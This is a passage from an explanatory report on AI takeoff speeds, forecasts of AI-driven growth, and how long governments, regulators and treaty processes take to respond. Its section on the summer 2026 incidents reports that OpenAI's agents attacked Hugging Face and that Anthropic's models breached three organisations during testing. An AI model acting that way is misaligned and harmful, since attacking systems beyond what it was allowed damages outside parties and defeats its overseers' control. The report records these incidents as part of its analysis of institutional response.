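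Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, also start near human level but offer two possible end points: AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-month takeoff is fast by their standard and moderate by Bostrom's. The choice of end point matters more than this difference in labels, since building the necessary robots and factories might take years after a superintelligent program exists.

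### Output and automated tasks

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that uses only world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output has to grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years, so even a "slow" takeoff would include faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

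In a slow takeoff by this test, AI transforms the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Governments would have at least four years from the start of the first unusually fast doubling of output to the end of the one-year doubling, and economic statistics would show the unusual growth. In a fast takeoff, the economy might look almost normal until shortly before output began to double every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to definitions based on output because people could lose control of AI before output changes much.

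Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) instead measures takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's central estimate was about three years. Cunningham and colleagues describe his framework as an early formal model of takeoff.

His model starts with the amount of computation needed to train AI for each of these levels. Better algorithms count as extra computation because they let the same chips achieve more. In the central case, the higher level requires about 10,000 times as much as the lower one. If this "effective computation" grew tenfold every year, AI would take four years to go from one level to the other. In the model, however, its growth speeds up because useful AI attracts investment and helps researchers improve chips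 and software.

The estimate depends most on the 10,000-fold gap, which nobody has measured. At the same pace of tenfold a year, a 100-fold gap would take two years to close and a millionfold gap would take six. Davidson defines takeoff by what AI could do, so firms might still employ people for many of the tasks after it had ended.

### One future under several definitions

An invented example shows how far these definitions can diverge. Suppose world output follows this path:

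| Year | Growth over the previous year | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 |
| 1 | 12% | 112 |
| 2 | 17% | 131 |
| 3 | 22% | 160 |
| 4 | 27% | 203 |
| 5 | 45% | 294 |
| 6 | 100% | 589 |

In one takeoff scenario, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in year 0. After four and a half years it can do all of them, which makes it about as capable as people. It becomes superintelligent three months later. Robots take longer to build, so machines do almost all productive work only after eight years.

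| Definition | Period it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Unusual growth in year 0 to the start of yearly doubling in year 5 | Five years, slower than the three he described |
| Christiano | Four-year doubling by year 4, yearly doubling by year 6 | Slow |
| Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | Four and a half years, slower than his central estimate |
| Bostrom | Human level to superintelligence | Three months, moderate |
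| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, by capability | Human level to superintelligence | Three months, fast |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, by economic role | Human level to machines doing almost all work | Three and a half years, slow |

If a government started work in year 0 on a rule that takes five years to make, the rule would take effect in year 5, a year before output has doubled in a single year but three months after AI has become superintelligent. The rule might be early enough to help displaced workers but too late to set conditions on how companies build superintelligent systems. If the government waited to start until AI reached human level, it would miss both dates.

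### The size of a software explosion

Davidson and Tom Houlden study a shorter and more dramatic part of takeoff in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They start from the point when AI has fully automated AI research, assume the stock of computing hardware stays fixed, and estimate how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into a single year.

Because nobody knows the main quantities, Davidson and Houlden gave each a range of plausible values. They drew values at random from those ranges, ran the model many times and counted the outcomes, a method known as a Monte Carlo simulation. The ranges covered:

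- the jump in the pace of software progress when AI takes over the research, which is about eightfold in the central case and between twofold and 32-fold overall
- the returns to research effort, r, with a central value of 1.2
- the distance to the limits of software, which they put between a millionfold and a 10^16-fold improvement in efficiency

"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" estimates a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These are years of total progress, which recently came from both better software and more hardware. To match three years of that progress, software alone would have to improve by more than it normally does in three years.

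The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues left out the initial jump and the limits on software improvement. Including the jump makes the first year much faster. The largest explosions become less likely once the limits are included, because software may run out of possible improvements before it makes ten years' worth of progress.

The limits are also the least certain part of the model. Davidson based them on interviews about how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. Replying to a critic, he agreed that the true uncertainty is far larger than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% figure is therefore less reliable than the 60% figure, because a ten-year leap depends much more on how far away the limits are.

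In a later paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Davidson examined whether shortages of training data could stop AI progress from accelerating. He doubts they would, but expects them to slow the acceleration.

Both probabilities assume that AI has already automated all AI research, so neither is a forecast for a particular year. They suggest that institutions would have little time to respond after that point. In the more likely outcome, an assessment that took a regulator a year to finish would be out of date by about three years of AI progress when it was published.

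### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI matching the best human programmers at AI research in March 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of the year. Governments would have about nine months between the two events.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It found that progress on the measurable predictions had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If every later stage took proportionately longer, superhuman programming would arrive in early 2028 and superintelligence in the first half of 2029. The gap between them would grow from nine months to about 14.

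That adjustment may be wrong in either direction. The comparison ended before most of the faster progress that METR later measured at Anthropic, which would move the dates earlier again. The comparison also provides almost no evidence about the 14 months, because their length depends on how much AI can speed up its own development once it has taken over the research, and in 2025 it had taken over very little.

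### Surveys

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

These figures are much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, but they can be consistent with it because the survey asked about a threefold acceleration by a fixed date, whereas Davidson and Houlden assumed full automation. If an acceleration of this size happened only after full automation, and then had a 60% chance, the experts' answer would imply a 33% chance of full automation by about 2029, and the superforecasters' answer about 13%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about when AI will automate research, and less of it about what happens afterwards.

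Later evidence favours the experts' higher estimate, though it comes from one company. METR's 2026 assessment found that progress at Anthropic had already nearly doubled in speed. The survey was a pilot with few respondents, so a handful of different participants could have changed either median.

Most larger surveys have asked when advanced AI will arrive, and many institutions plan around such dates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a smaller 2024 survey, 63% of AI researchers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do almost any intellectual task a person can, within 20 years.

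Forecasters also expect general AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. The expected wait fell from 42 years to six in about six years. A government that relied on the 2020 forecast and planned to begin preparing in 2040 would now expect to start eight years after the median arrival date.

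### Forecasts of economic growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts from economists, banks and research institutes. In the lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.07 percentage points to yearly growth. Forecasts from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are also below one point, as was a 2024 forecast from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2025, the OECD forecast 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI, such as the United States. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel give a similar range, while the bank Goldman Sachs and the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek expect larger effects. The highest forecasts come from a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh and from Epoch AI's *GATE*.

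Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought superintelligence could raise economic growth to 30% a year or more, possibly enough for the economy to double several times a year.

The table adds the smaller estimates of AI's effect to growth of 2% a year, so that they can be compared with the forecasts from Korinek and Suh, *GATE* and Aschenbrenner, which are for total growth. The comparison is still rough, because some forecasts are for total factor productivity, others are for output per worker or total output, and the IMF's is for Europe.

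| Forecast | Effect of AI | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Growth stays at 2% | 35 years |
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | 34 years |
| Penn Wharton | +0.15 points | 33 years |
| IMF | +0.2 points | 32 years |
| OECD in 2024, for the United States | +0.25 to 0.6 points | 27 to 31 years |
| OECD in 2025, for the most exposed countries | +0.4 to 1.3 points | 21 to 29 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 to 1.3 points | 21 to 26 years |
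| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | 20 years |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | +2.8 points for a decade | 15 years at that rate |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% growth | 4.2 years |
| *GATE* | 30% growth | 2.6 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% growth or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Hanson | A new growth mode | A week to a month |

None of the 14 forecasts gives a doubling time between about four and 15 years. Korinek co-wrote forecasts on both sides of that gap. In the slower one, he, Baily and Brynjolfsson assumed that AI makes people who do mental work about 30% more productive and speeds up innovation. In the faster one, he and Suh assumed that machines take over all work within 20 years, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Their version with full automation in five years also gives a doubling time of about four years, but reaches it sooner.

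O'Neill and colleagues explain the wider disagreement in the same way. AI researchers who forecast very high growth expect AGI, while most economists leave it out of their forecasts. The low forecasts also assume only the abilities of models from around the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They could be right about what firms will gain from such models and still miss the effects of later systems.

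Acemoglu's arithmetic shows why this approach produces modest numbers. He combined estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. In his calculation, AI saves an average of 27% of labour costs on these tasks, and labour is only part of total costs, so productivity rises by no more than 0.71% over the decade. He lowers this to 0.53% because the remaining tasks may be harder for AI to learn than the ones researchers have studied.

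If firms automated all of the exposed 20% of tasks, the same calculation would give about 3% over ten years. Automating every task in the economy would give about 15%, or 1.4% a year, close to Goldman Sachs's forecast. The method can't produce growth of 30% a year at these savings, however widely firms use AI. Faster growth requires a different assumption, such as machines that replace workers altogether and help build more machines, or AI that greatly speeds up research.

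Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on exposure, adoption and savings more optimistically. Their median estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his 0.07. Their upper figure of 1.3 points assumes that AI will raise productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. A tenfold difference in this range matters little to a regulator. During the five years it takes to bring in a rule, output grows by 11% with an effect of 0.07 points and by 14% with 0.68 points. In Korinek and Suh's fast-growing economy, it would more than double in that time.

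The high forecasts depend just as heavily on their assumptions, and some of the people who made them do not treat the results as predictions. *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years. He thought growth that fast would take longer to arrive, and that the model might be wrong.

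## How long governments and regulators take to act

Forecasts of AI-driven growth differ by decades, but governments keep fairly good records of how long they take to act. Legislatures publish the dates they receive and pass bills, and American agencies publish their proposed and final rules. These records mostly cover the middle of a response. Nobody records when officials could first have noticed a problem or when a new rule began to make a difference.

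### The four parts of institutional lag

Economists have studied delay most closely in recessions, because a government that responds too late can make things worse. Friedman, in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, an essay first published in 1948, divided the delay into the time before policymakers recognise a need for action, the time before they act, and the time before the action has an effect. He counted making a decision and carrying it out as one step. For laws and regulations each of these can take years, so it helps to separate them:

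| Part of the lag | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A problem appears | Officials accept that they need to respond |
| Decision | Officials accept that they need to respond | They adopt a measure |
| Implementation | They adopt a measure | People have to comply with it, or receive the money |
| Effect | The measure applies | The problem shrinks |

Economists now usually distinguish the inside lag, which lasts until the government acts, from the outside lag between the action and its effect. The Macmillan textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* compares policymakers to the pilot of a ship, which turns long after the pilot moves the rudder. A novice steers too far, notices the mistake and then steers too far the other way. If output rises and falls over a four-year cycle and a stimulus takes two years to work, a stimulus ordered at the bottom of the slump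 would take effect at the top of the boom.

Friedman thought that the policy tools governments can use soonest probably take the longest to affect the economy. A central bank can buy bonds or change its lending rate almost at once. Changing taxes takes longer, because tax offices and employers need new forms and procedures, and changing public spending takes longest, because projects need time to start. But new spending creates jobs almost immediately, while cheaper credit takes time to spread through the economy. Friedman called much of this analysis "highly conjectural", since nobody had reliable measurements of the delay between a policy action and its effects.

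*The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation* (2002), a Bank of England study of Britain and the United States between 1953 and 2001, found that a central bank's action takes more than a year to have its greatest effect on inflation. Better information technology and more sophisticated financial markets had not shortened this lag much. Cagan and Schwartz point out that a long delay between action and effect (the outside lag) can cancel the advantage of acting quickly (a short inside lag). AI might help officials decide faster without making firms and households respond any sooner.

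Friedman proposed making part of the response automatic. A worker who loses a job pays less tax and can claim benefits under existing rules, so government support rises without a new decision. This removes the recognition lag and most of the decision lag, though the effect still takes time.

Fixed procedures can slow a decision even when everyone wants to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how American regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A 15-day wait hardly matters for most medicines, but at the time thousands of people were dying of COVID every day.

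### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Lawyers and ethicists use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his co-authors developed the idea in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). They argued that the gap was growing because technologies were changing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower, and because many laws assumed that the technology they governed would stay the same.

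For example, an American privacy law of 1986 allowed investigators to obtain emails more than 180 days old from a service provider without a warrant. Few people at the time kept messages on a provider's computers for that long. Two decades later, the rule was still in force, although millions stored years of private correspondence there.

The problem is smaller where laws are general. Fraud is illegal whether the criminal uses a letter or an AI system, and courts can apply negligence law to machines that did not exist when the law was developed. Governments need new legislation mainly when a technology creates a harm that no existing law covers, or when a regulator lacks the powers or information it needs.

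MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology is equivalent to slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. Living through a tenfold speed-up would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its normal pace. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, the economist Philippe Aghion worries that slow institutions could also reduce the benefits of AI, because education and competition policy have to adapt before the whole economy can gain from it.

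*The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) explains why acting sooner doesn't always solve the problem. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive.

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, but asked for more research. Convincing evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children appeared about half a century later, by which time refineries and car engines depended on lead. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

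Rapid growth makes the dilemma worse. If a technology takes 30 years to spread, governments may have a decade in which its effects are clear and changing it is still affordable. If it spreads in three years, they may have only one year, and careful research on its effects could take longer than that.

### Passing a European law

Most European Union (EU) laws begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. Between 2019 and 2024, the average time from proposal to signature was 20 months, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, which covers 415 laws. Excluding urgent laws, the average was 24 months.

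How long an EU law takes to pass depends strongly on how soon Parliament and the Council agree. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives an average of 17 months for laws agreed at first reading and 39 months for those that needed a second. The share agreed at first reading rose from 28% between 1999 and 2004 to 86% between 2019 and 2024.

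These averages include only laws that passed, so they leave out the hardest cases. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the same five years, and about 120 were still pending at the end. A 2016 proposal on social security for people who move between countries led to provisional agreements in 2019 and 2021, but the national governments rejected both. Governments also spent ten years blocking a law on the number of women on company boards before it passed.

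Urgent laws pass far more quickly. Parliament used its urgent procedure 61 times, mostly for measures on Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and those laws took an average of 1.7 months. The Commission proposed a law to increase ammunition production on 3 May 2023, and the presidents of the institutions signed it on 20 July. A capital increase for the European Investment Fund took just over five weeks in late 2020.

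Most of these measures were narrow or temporary, and nearly everyone supported them. Parliament approved the investment measure without amendment, by 652 votes to 30. Speed also reduced scrutiny. Between 2020 and 2023, the Commission made 14 emergency proposals under a treaty article that gives Parliament no role, and its members complained that they often received little explanation.

### Writing an American rule

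In the United States, Congress usually leaves the details of regulation to agencies. An agency drafts a rule, publishes it for comment, revises it and publishes the final version. Estimates of how long this takes vary from about one year to four:

| Study | Rules covered | Begins | Time to final publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 rules, 2006–2008 | Agency starts work | Just over 4 years on average |
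| Public Citizen | Rules with large economic effects | First listing in the government's regulatory agenda | About 2.5 years on average |
| Cato Institute | 361 rules with large economic effects, 2005–2014 | First listing in the same agenda | 401 days for the median rule |

The first figure comes from *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. That figure counts from an earlier starting point, which explains much of the difference. In most of the 16 cases, the agency took at least as long to prepare the proposed rule as to finalize it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than three and a half years on a proposal about ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, and then finished the rule in six months. GAO's sample was too small to represent all agencies, and the starting dates were the agencies' own estimates.

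The other two studies start from the same point. Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stronger regulation, calculated a mean, which a few very slow rules can raise sharply. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* found that 46% of rules took less than a year and 11% took more than five. Cato generally favours less regulation and argues that agencies already work too quickly, so each organisation had a reason to prefer the figure it published.

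The times vary more between agencies than between studies. GAO's averages were about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, three for the Department of Transportation, five and a half for the EPA and seven for the FDA. One FDA rule, on the information drug labels give doctors, took nearly 14 years.

Workplace safety rules take even longer. According to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took an average of 12 years on each rule with a large economic effect. Its rule on silica dust, which causes lung disease, took more than 19 years. Cato attributes the slow pace to strong industry opposition, which the agency expects and prepares for.

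Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that economically significant rules took an average of 4.4 years when the agency also asked for comments before drafting a proposal, about twice as long as other economically significant rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cautions that this step may not cause the delay, because agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or controversial.

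Agencies can also save time by skipping steps. GAO found that they issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal for comment. How fast agencies act also depends on their priorities. After Congress reformed banking and health insurance in 2010, agencies completed 61 major rules on those subjects by the end of 2012. Cato warns that hurried rules often rest on weak analysis and may fail in court.

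Major rules normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, as GAO notes, and agencies often give companies months or years to comply. Lawsuits can add more time, which none of the three studies counted.

### Agreeing a treaty

Treaties can take longer than domestic laws because a majority cannot bind a country that refuses to join. In December 1961, the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, just over eight years after the Assembly's call. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, during the talks, and the treaty recognised it as a nuclear power.

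The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by restricting chemicals that were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy ozone. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, fourteen and a half years after the warning.

Most of the time it took to reach the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, was spent recognizing the problem and building agreement. The final negotiations lasted only about nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. By then British scientists had reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The ozone layer's recovery will take longest, because the chemicals remain in the atmosphere for decades. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations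 estimated in 2022 that Antarctic ozone would recover to its 1980 level around 2066.

### How governments act within days

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. It used emergency powers that Congress had given it in the 1930s, so it did not need a new law, and a small group of officials could make the decision.

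Rescuing the banks needed a new law. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September 2008, and the House of Representatives rejected an expanded version on 29 September. American share prices fell by about 7% that day. The House passed a revised bill on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Treasury paid the first large banks on 28 October.

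In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote an emergency plan for the banks called "Break the Glass". It set out several options, including buying bad assets and investing directly in banks. The government presented the later rescue law as a way to buy bad assets, but the law's broad wording let it invest in banks when that looked more effective.

Congress acted even faster during the pandemic. Senators introduced the CARES Act on 19 March 2020, the Senate passed it by 96 votes to none, and President Trump signed it on 27 March, eight days after it was introduced. The act provided about $2.2 trillion in aid, and many households had payments in their bank accounts by mid-April.

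Central banks moved faster still. On Sunday 15 March 2020, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero. On 23 March it announced that it would buy companies' bonds. Borrowing costs for large companies began to fall well before the Fed bought any bonds in May, because investors believed the promise.

Stock exchanges can halt trading in a crash automatically, under rules set in advance. American regulators approved such rules, called "circuit breakers", about a year after the crash of October 1987. Under the current version, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

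Four conditions made these responses possible: a crisis that everyone could see, existing legal powers, a plan prepared in advance, and broad agreement on the remedy. The bank rescue lacked broad agreement at first, but falling share prices helped to create it. According to LibreTexts' *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, central banks usually act sooner than legislatures because one committee can decide on an interest rate, while a spending bill must go through hearings, negotiations and votes.

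But these examples look faster than they were because the count starts in the middle of a crisis. In both cases, recognizing the problem took much longer than passing a law. Problems with American mortgages disrupted European investment funds in August 2007, almost 14 months before Congress acted. Doctors confirmed the first American COVID case more than two months before the CARES Act.

### Laws on AI

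The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious law on AI so far, took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 to signature. That is nearly twice the EU average, and many of the act's duties begin much later.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign it | 3 years 2 months |
| August 2024 | It enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
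| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

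The technology changed while legislators were negotiating. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, in November 2022. Because the process was slow, legislators were able to add rules for such models before they finished, but enforcement still came almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The postponement entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of the postponed duties was due to apply (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The EU had taken more than three years to agree on the original rules.

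American states have acted faster, with narrower laws. A California senator introduced SB 53, a bill on safety at the largest AI companies, in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full effort took almost two years because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which made agreement easier.

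New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but it does not take effect until January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. An Illinois law against discrimination by AI in employment was introduced in February 2023 and took effect nearly three years later, in January 2026. About half of that time came after the governor signed it in August 2024.

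### The incidents of summer 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 tested how quickly companies and governments could respond without a new law. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and two outside organisations published full reports on 26 August.

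Other incidents took longer to come to light. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. The public and most officials could not respond to at least one of those incidents for three months or more.

Companies could act quickly once they knew about an incident. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said within five days that it would pause most training and testing of its most capable models. The US government's most visible response came on 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court.

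The accord was quick partly because it avoided the slowest steps: a vote in Congress, a public comment period and the creation of a new agency. The companies still have to put the controls and audits in place, and the signing doesn't show how long that will take or whether it will reduce the number of incidents.

### Are institutions always slow?

The measured lags range from almost nothing to more than a decade:

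| Response | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market circuit breaker | 7% fall in share prices | Trading stops | Almost immediate |
| Loan to AIG | Lehman's bankruptcy | Federal Reserve's approval | 1 day |
| CARES Act | Introduction | Signature | 8 days |
| American bank rescue | Lehman's bankruptcy | Signature | 18 days |
| Urgent EU law | Proposal | Signature | 1.7 months on average |
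| White House accord | Attack on Hugging Face | Signature | 2.6 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction | Entry into force | 1 year |
| American rule with large economic effects | First official listing | Final publication | 1.1 years (median) |
| EU law | Proposal | Signature | 1.7 years on average |
| EPA rules studied by GAO | Start of work | Final publication | 5.5 years on average |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposal | Duties apply | 6.6 to 7.3 years |
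| Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN resolution | Entry into force | 8.3 years |
| OSHA rule with large economic effects | First official listing | Final publication | 12 years on average |
| Montreal Protocol | Scientific warning | Entry into force | 14.5 years |

Institutions sometimes act quickly. In most of the fast cases, they gave people money, lent it or suspended an existing rule, so few powerful groups had a reason to object. The slowest actions usually required companies or countries to give something up. OSHA's rules and the AI Act's high-risk duties, for example, impose costs on firms that can lobby or go to court.

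The 61 rules on banking and health insurance are an exception. Many of them imposed large costs, but agencies still finished them within about two years. Congress had already settled the main arguments when it passed the underlying laws, and it had set deadlines. A government that wanted to act as quickly on AI would probably have to pass the underlying law before an emergency.

Several of the four conditions that let governments act quickly may be missing in a fast takeoff. Falling share prices and full hospitals were obvious, but people outside a company may not be able to see that its AI research has sped up. Experts also agree much less about how to control a dangerous AI system than economists did about lending to banks in a panic.

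Five years is a reasonable estimate of how long a contested safety rule takes in normal times. It is close to the EPA's average in GAO's sample, and to the time between the AI Act's proposal and the start of the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A measure that officials have already drafted and have the legal power to use would more realistically take a few days or weeks.

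## Calculating the response window

Whether a five-year rule or a two-week emergency measure comes in time depends on the length of the response window, which nobody can observe in advance. People can estimate it by compressing a historical timeline, by counting how many times something doubles while an institution prepares to respond, or by counting the doublings between a warning and the point of no return. These methods can give different answers for the same policy.

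For example, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their own research. The reports could cover the share of research contributions that AI produces, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either do not properly cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify what to measure. Judging by past lags, governments might need five years to introduce the requirement if companies fought it, 18 months if governments passed it as a narrow law, and two weeks if they had already drafted it and had the legal power to impose it.

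### Speeding up history

In a thought experiment, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replays the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

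| Event | Real length | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 6 years | 7 months |
| Manhattan Project to Hiroshima | 3 years | About 3 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |
| Choosing the blockade of Cuba | 4 to 5 days | 10 to 12 hours |

The last row uses the same division with dates from The New York Review of Books. Kennedy began considering his response on 16 October 1962 and chose a partial naval blockade on 20 or 21 October.

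His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A fourfold or fivefold speed-up, well short of tenfold, would have cut the four or five days to one.

Robert Kennedy had a reason to stress the dangers of a fast decision, because he took credit for a slow one. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to his own memoir, in which he claimed to have led the supporters of a blockade against advisers who wanted military action. Better planning might also have made a fast decision safer. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, recalled that in September nobody had thought it necessary to consider what to do if the Soviet Union ignored American warnings.

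Crises probably do not get shorter in proportion to technological progress. If everything ran ten times as fast, including human thought, the same events would follow in the same order and people could do just as much thinking before each one. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill questions whether such a uniform speed-up would make a meaningful difference. His argument depends on technology speeding up while people and institutions do not.

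But in that case the missile crisis might not have lasted 31 hours, because its length depended on how long ships took to cross the Atlantic, letters took to pass between the two leaders, and each side took to decide. Some technologies give leaders more time to think during a crisis, such as the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a year after messages between them had taken hours. Others leave less time, such as long-range missiles, which need about half an hour to reach their targets, where bombers needed hours.

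Physical work also limits how much anyone could shorten the timeline. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that empirical investigation takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove. Finishing the Manhattan Project in three months would have required building reactors and uranium plants ten times as fast, as well as solving the physics ten times as fast.

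Faster progress might make crises more frequent instead of shorter. Suppose new technology causes an emergency every five years and governments need a year to deal with each one. They would be dealing with an emergency about a fifth of the time. If emergencies came ten times as often and each still took a year, governments would face two at once on average.

To find a deadline for the reporting duty this way, officials would have to pick a past episode that resembles the danger. If AI developed ten times as fast as the atomic bomb did, they would have about three months, measured from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima, or around 200 days, measured from the discovery of fission to the first bomb test. Reports under the two-week duty would arrive in time on either count, and reports under the 18-month duty would arrive too late, but a different episode could give a window of years.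 MacAskill and Moorhouse use the replay to show how disruptive rapid change would be, and do not derive a deadline from it.

### Counting doublings during the lag

A simple formula gives the change in a quantity while an institution prepares its response:

growth during the lag = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If the lag is 18 months and the doubling time is 4.5 months, the quantity doubles four times and becomes 16 times as large. The table gives this growth factor for the three versions of the reporting duty.

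| What doubles | Doubling time | Two weeks | 18 months | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growing 3% a year | 23.4 years | 1.001 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Output growing 30% a year | 2.6 years | 1.01 | 1.48 | 3.71 |
| Output growing 100% a year | 1 year | 1.03 | 2.83 | 32 |
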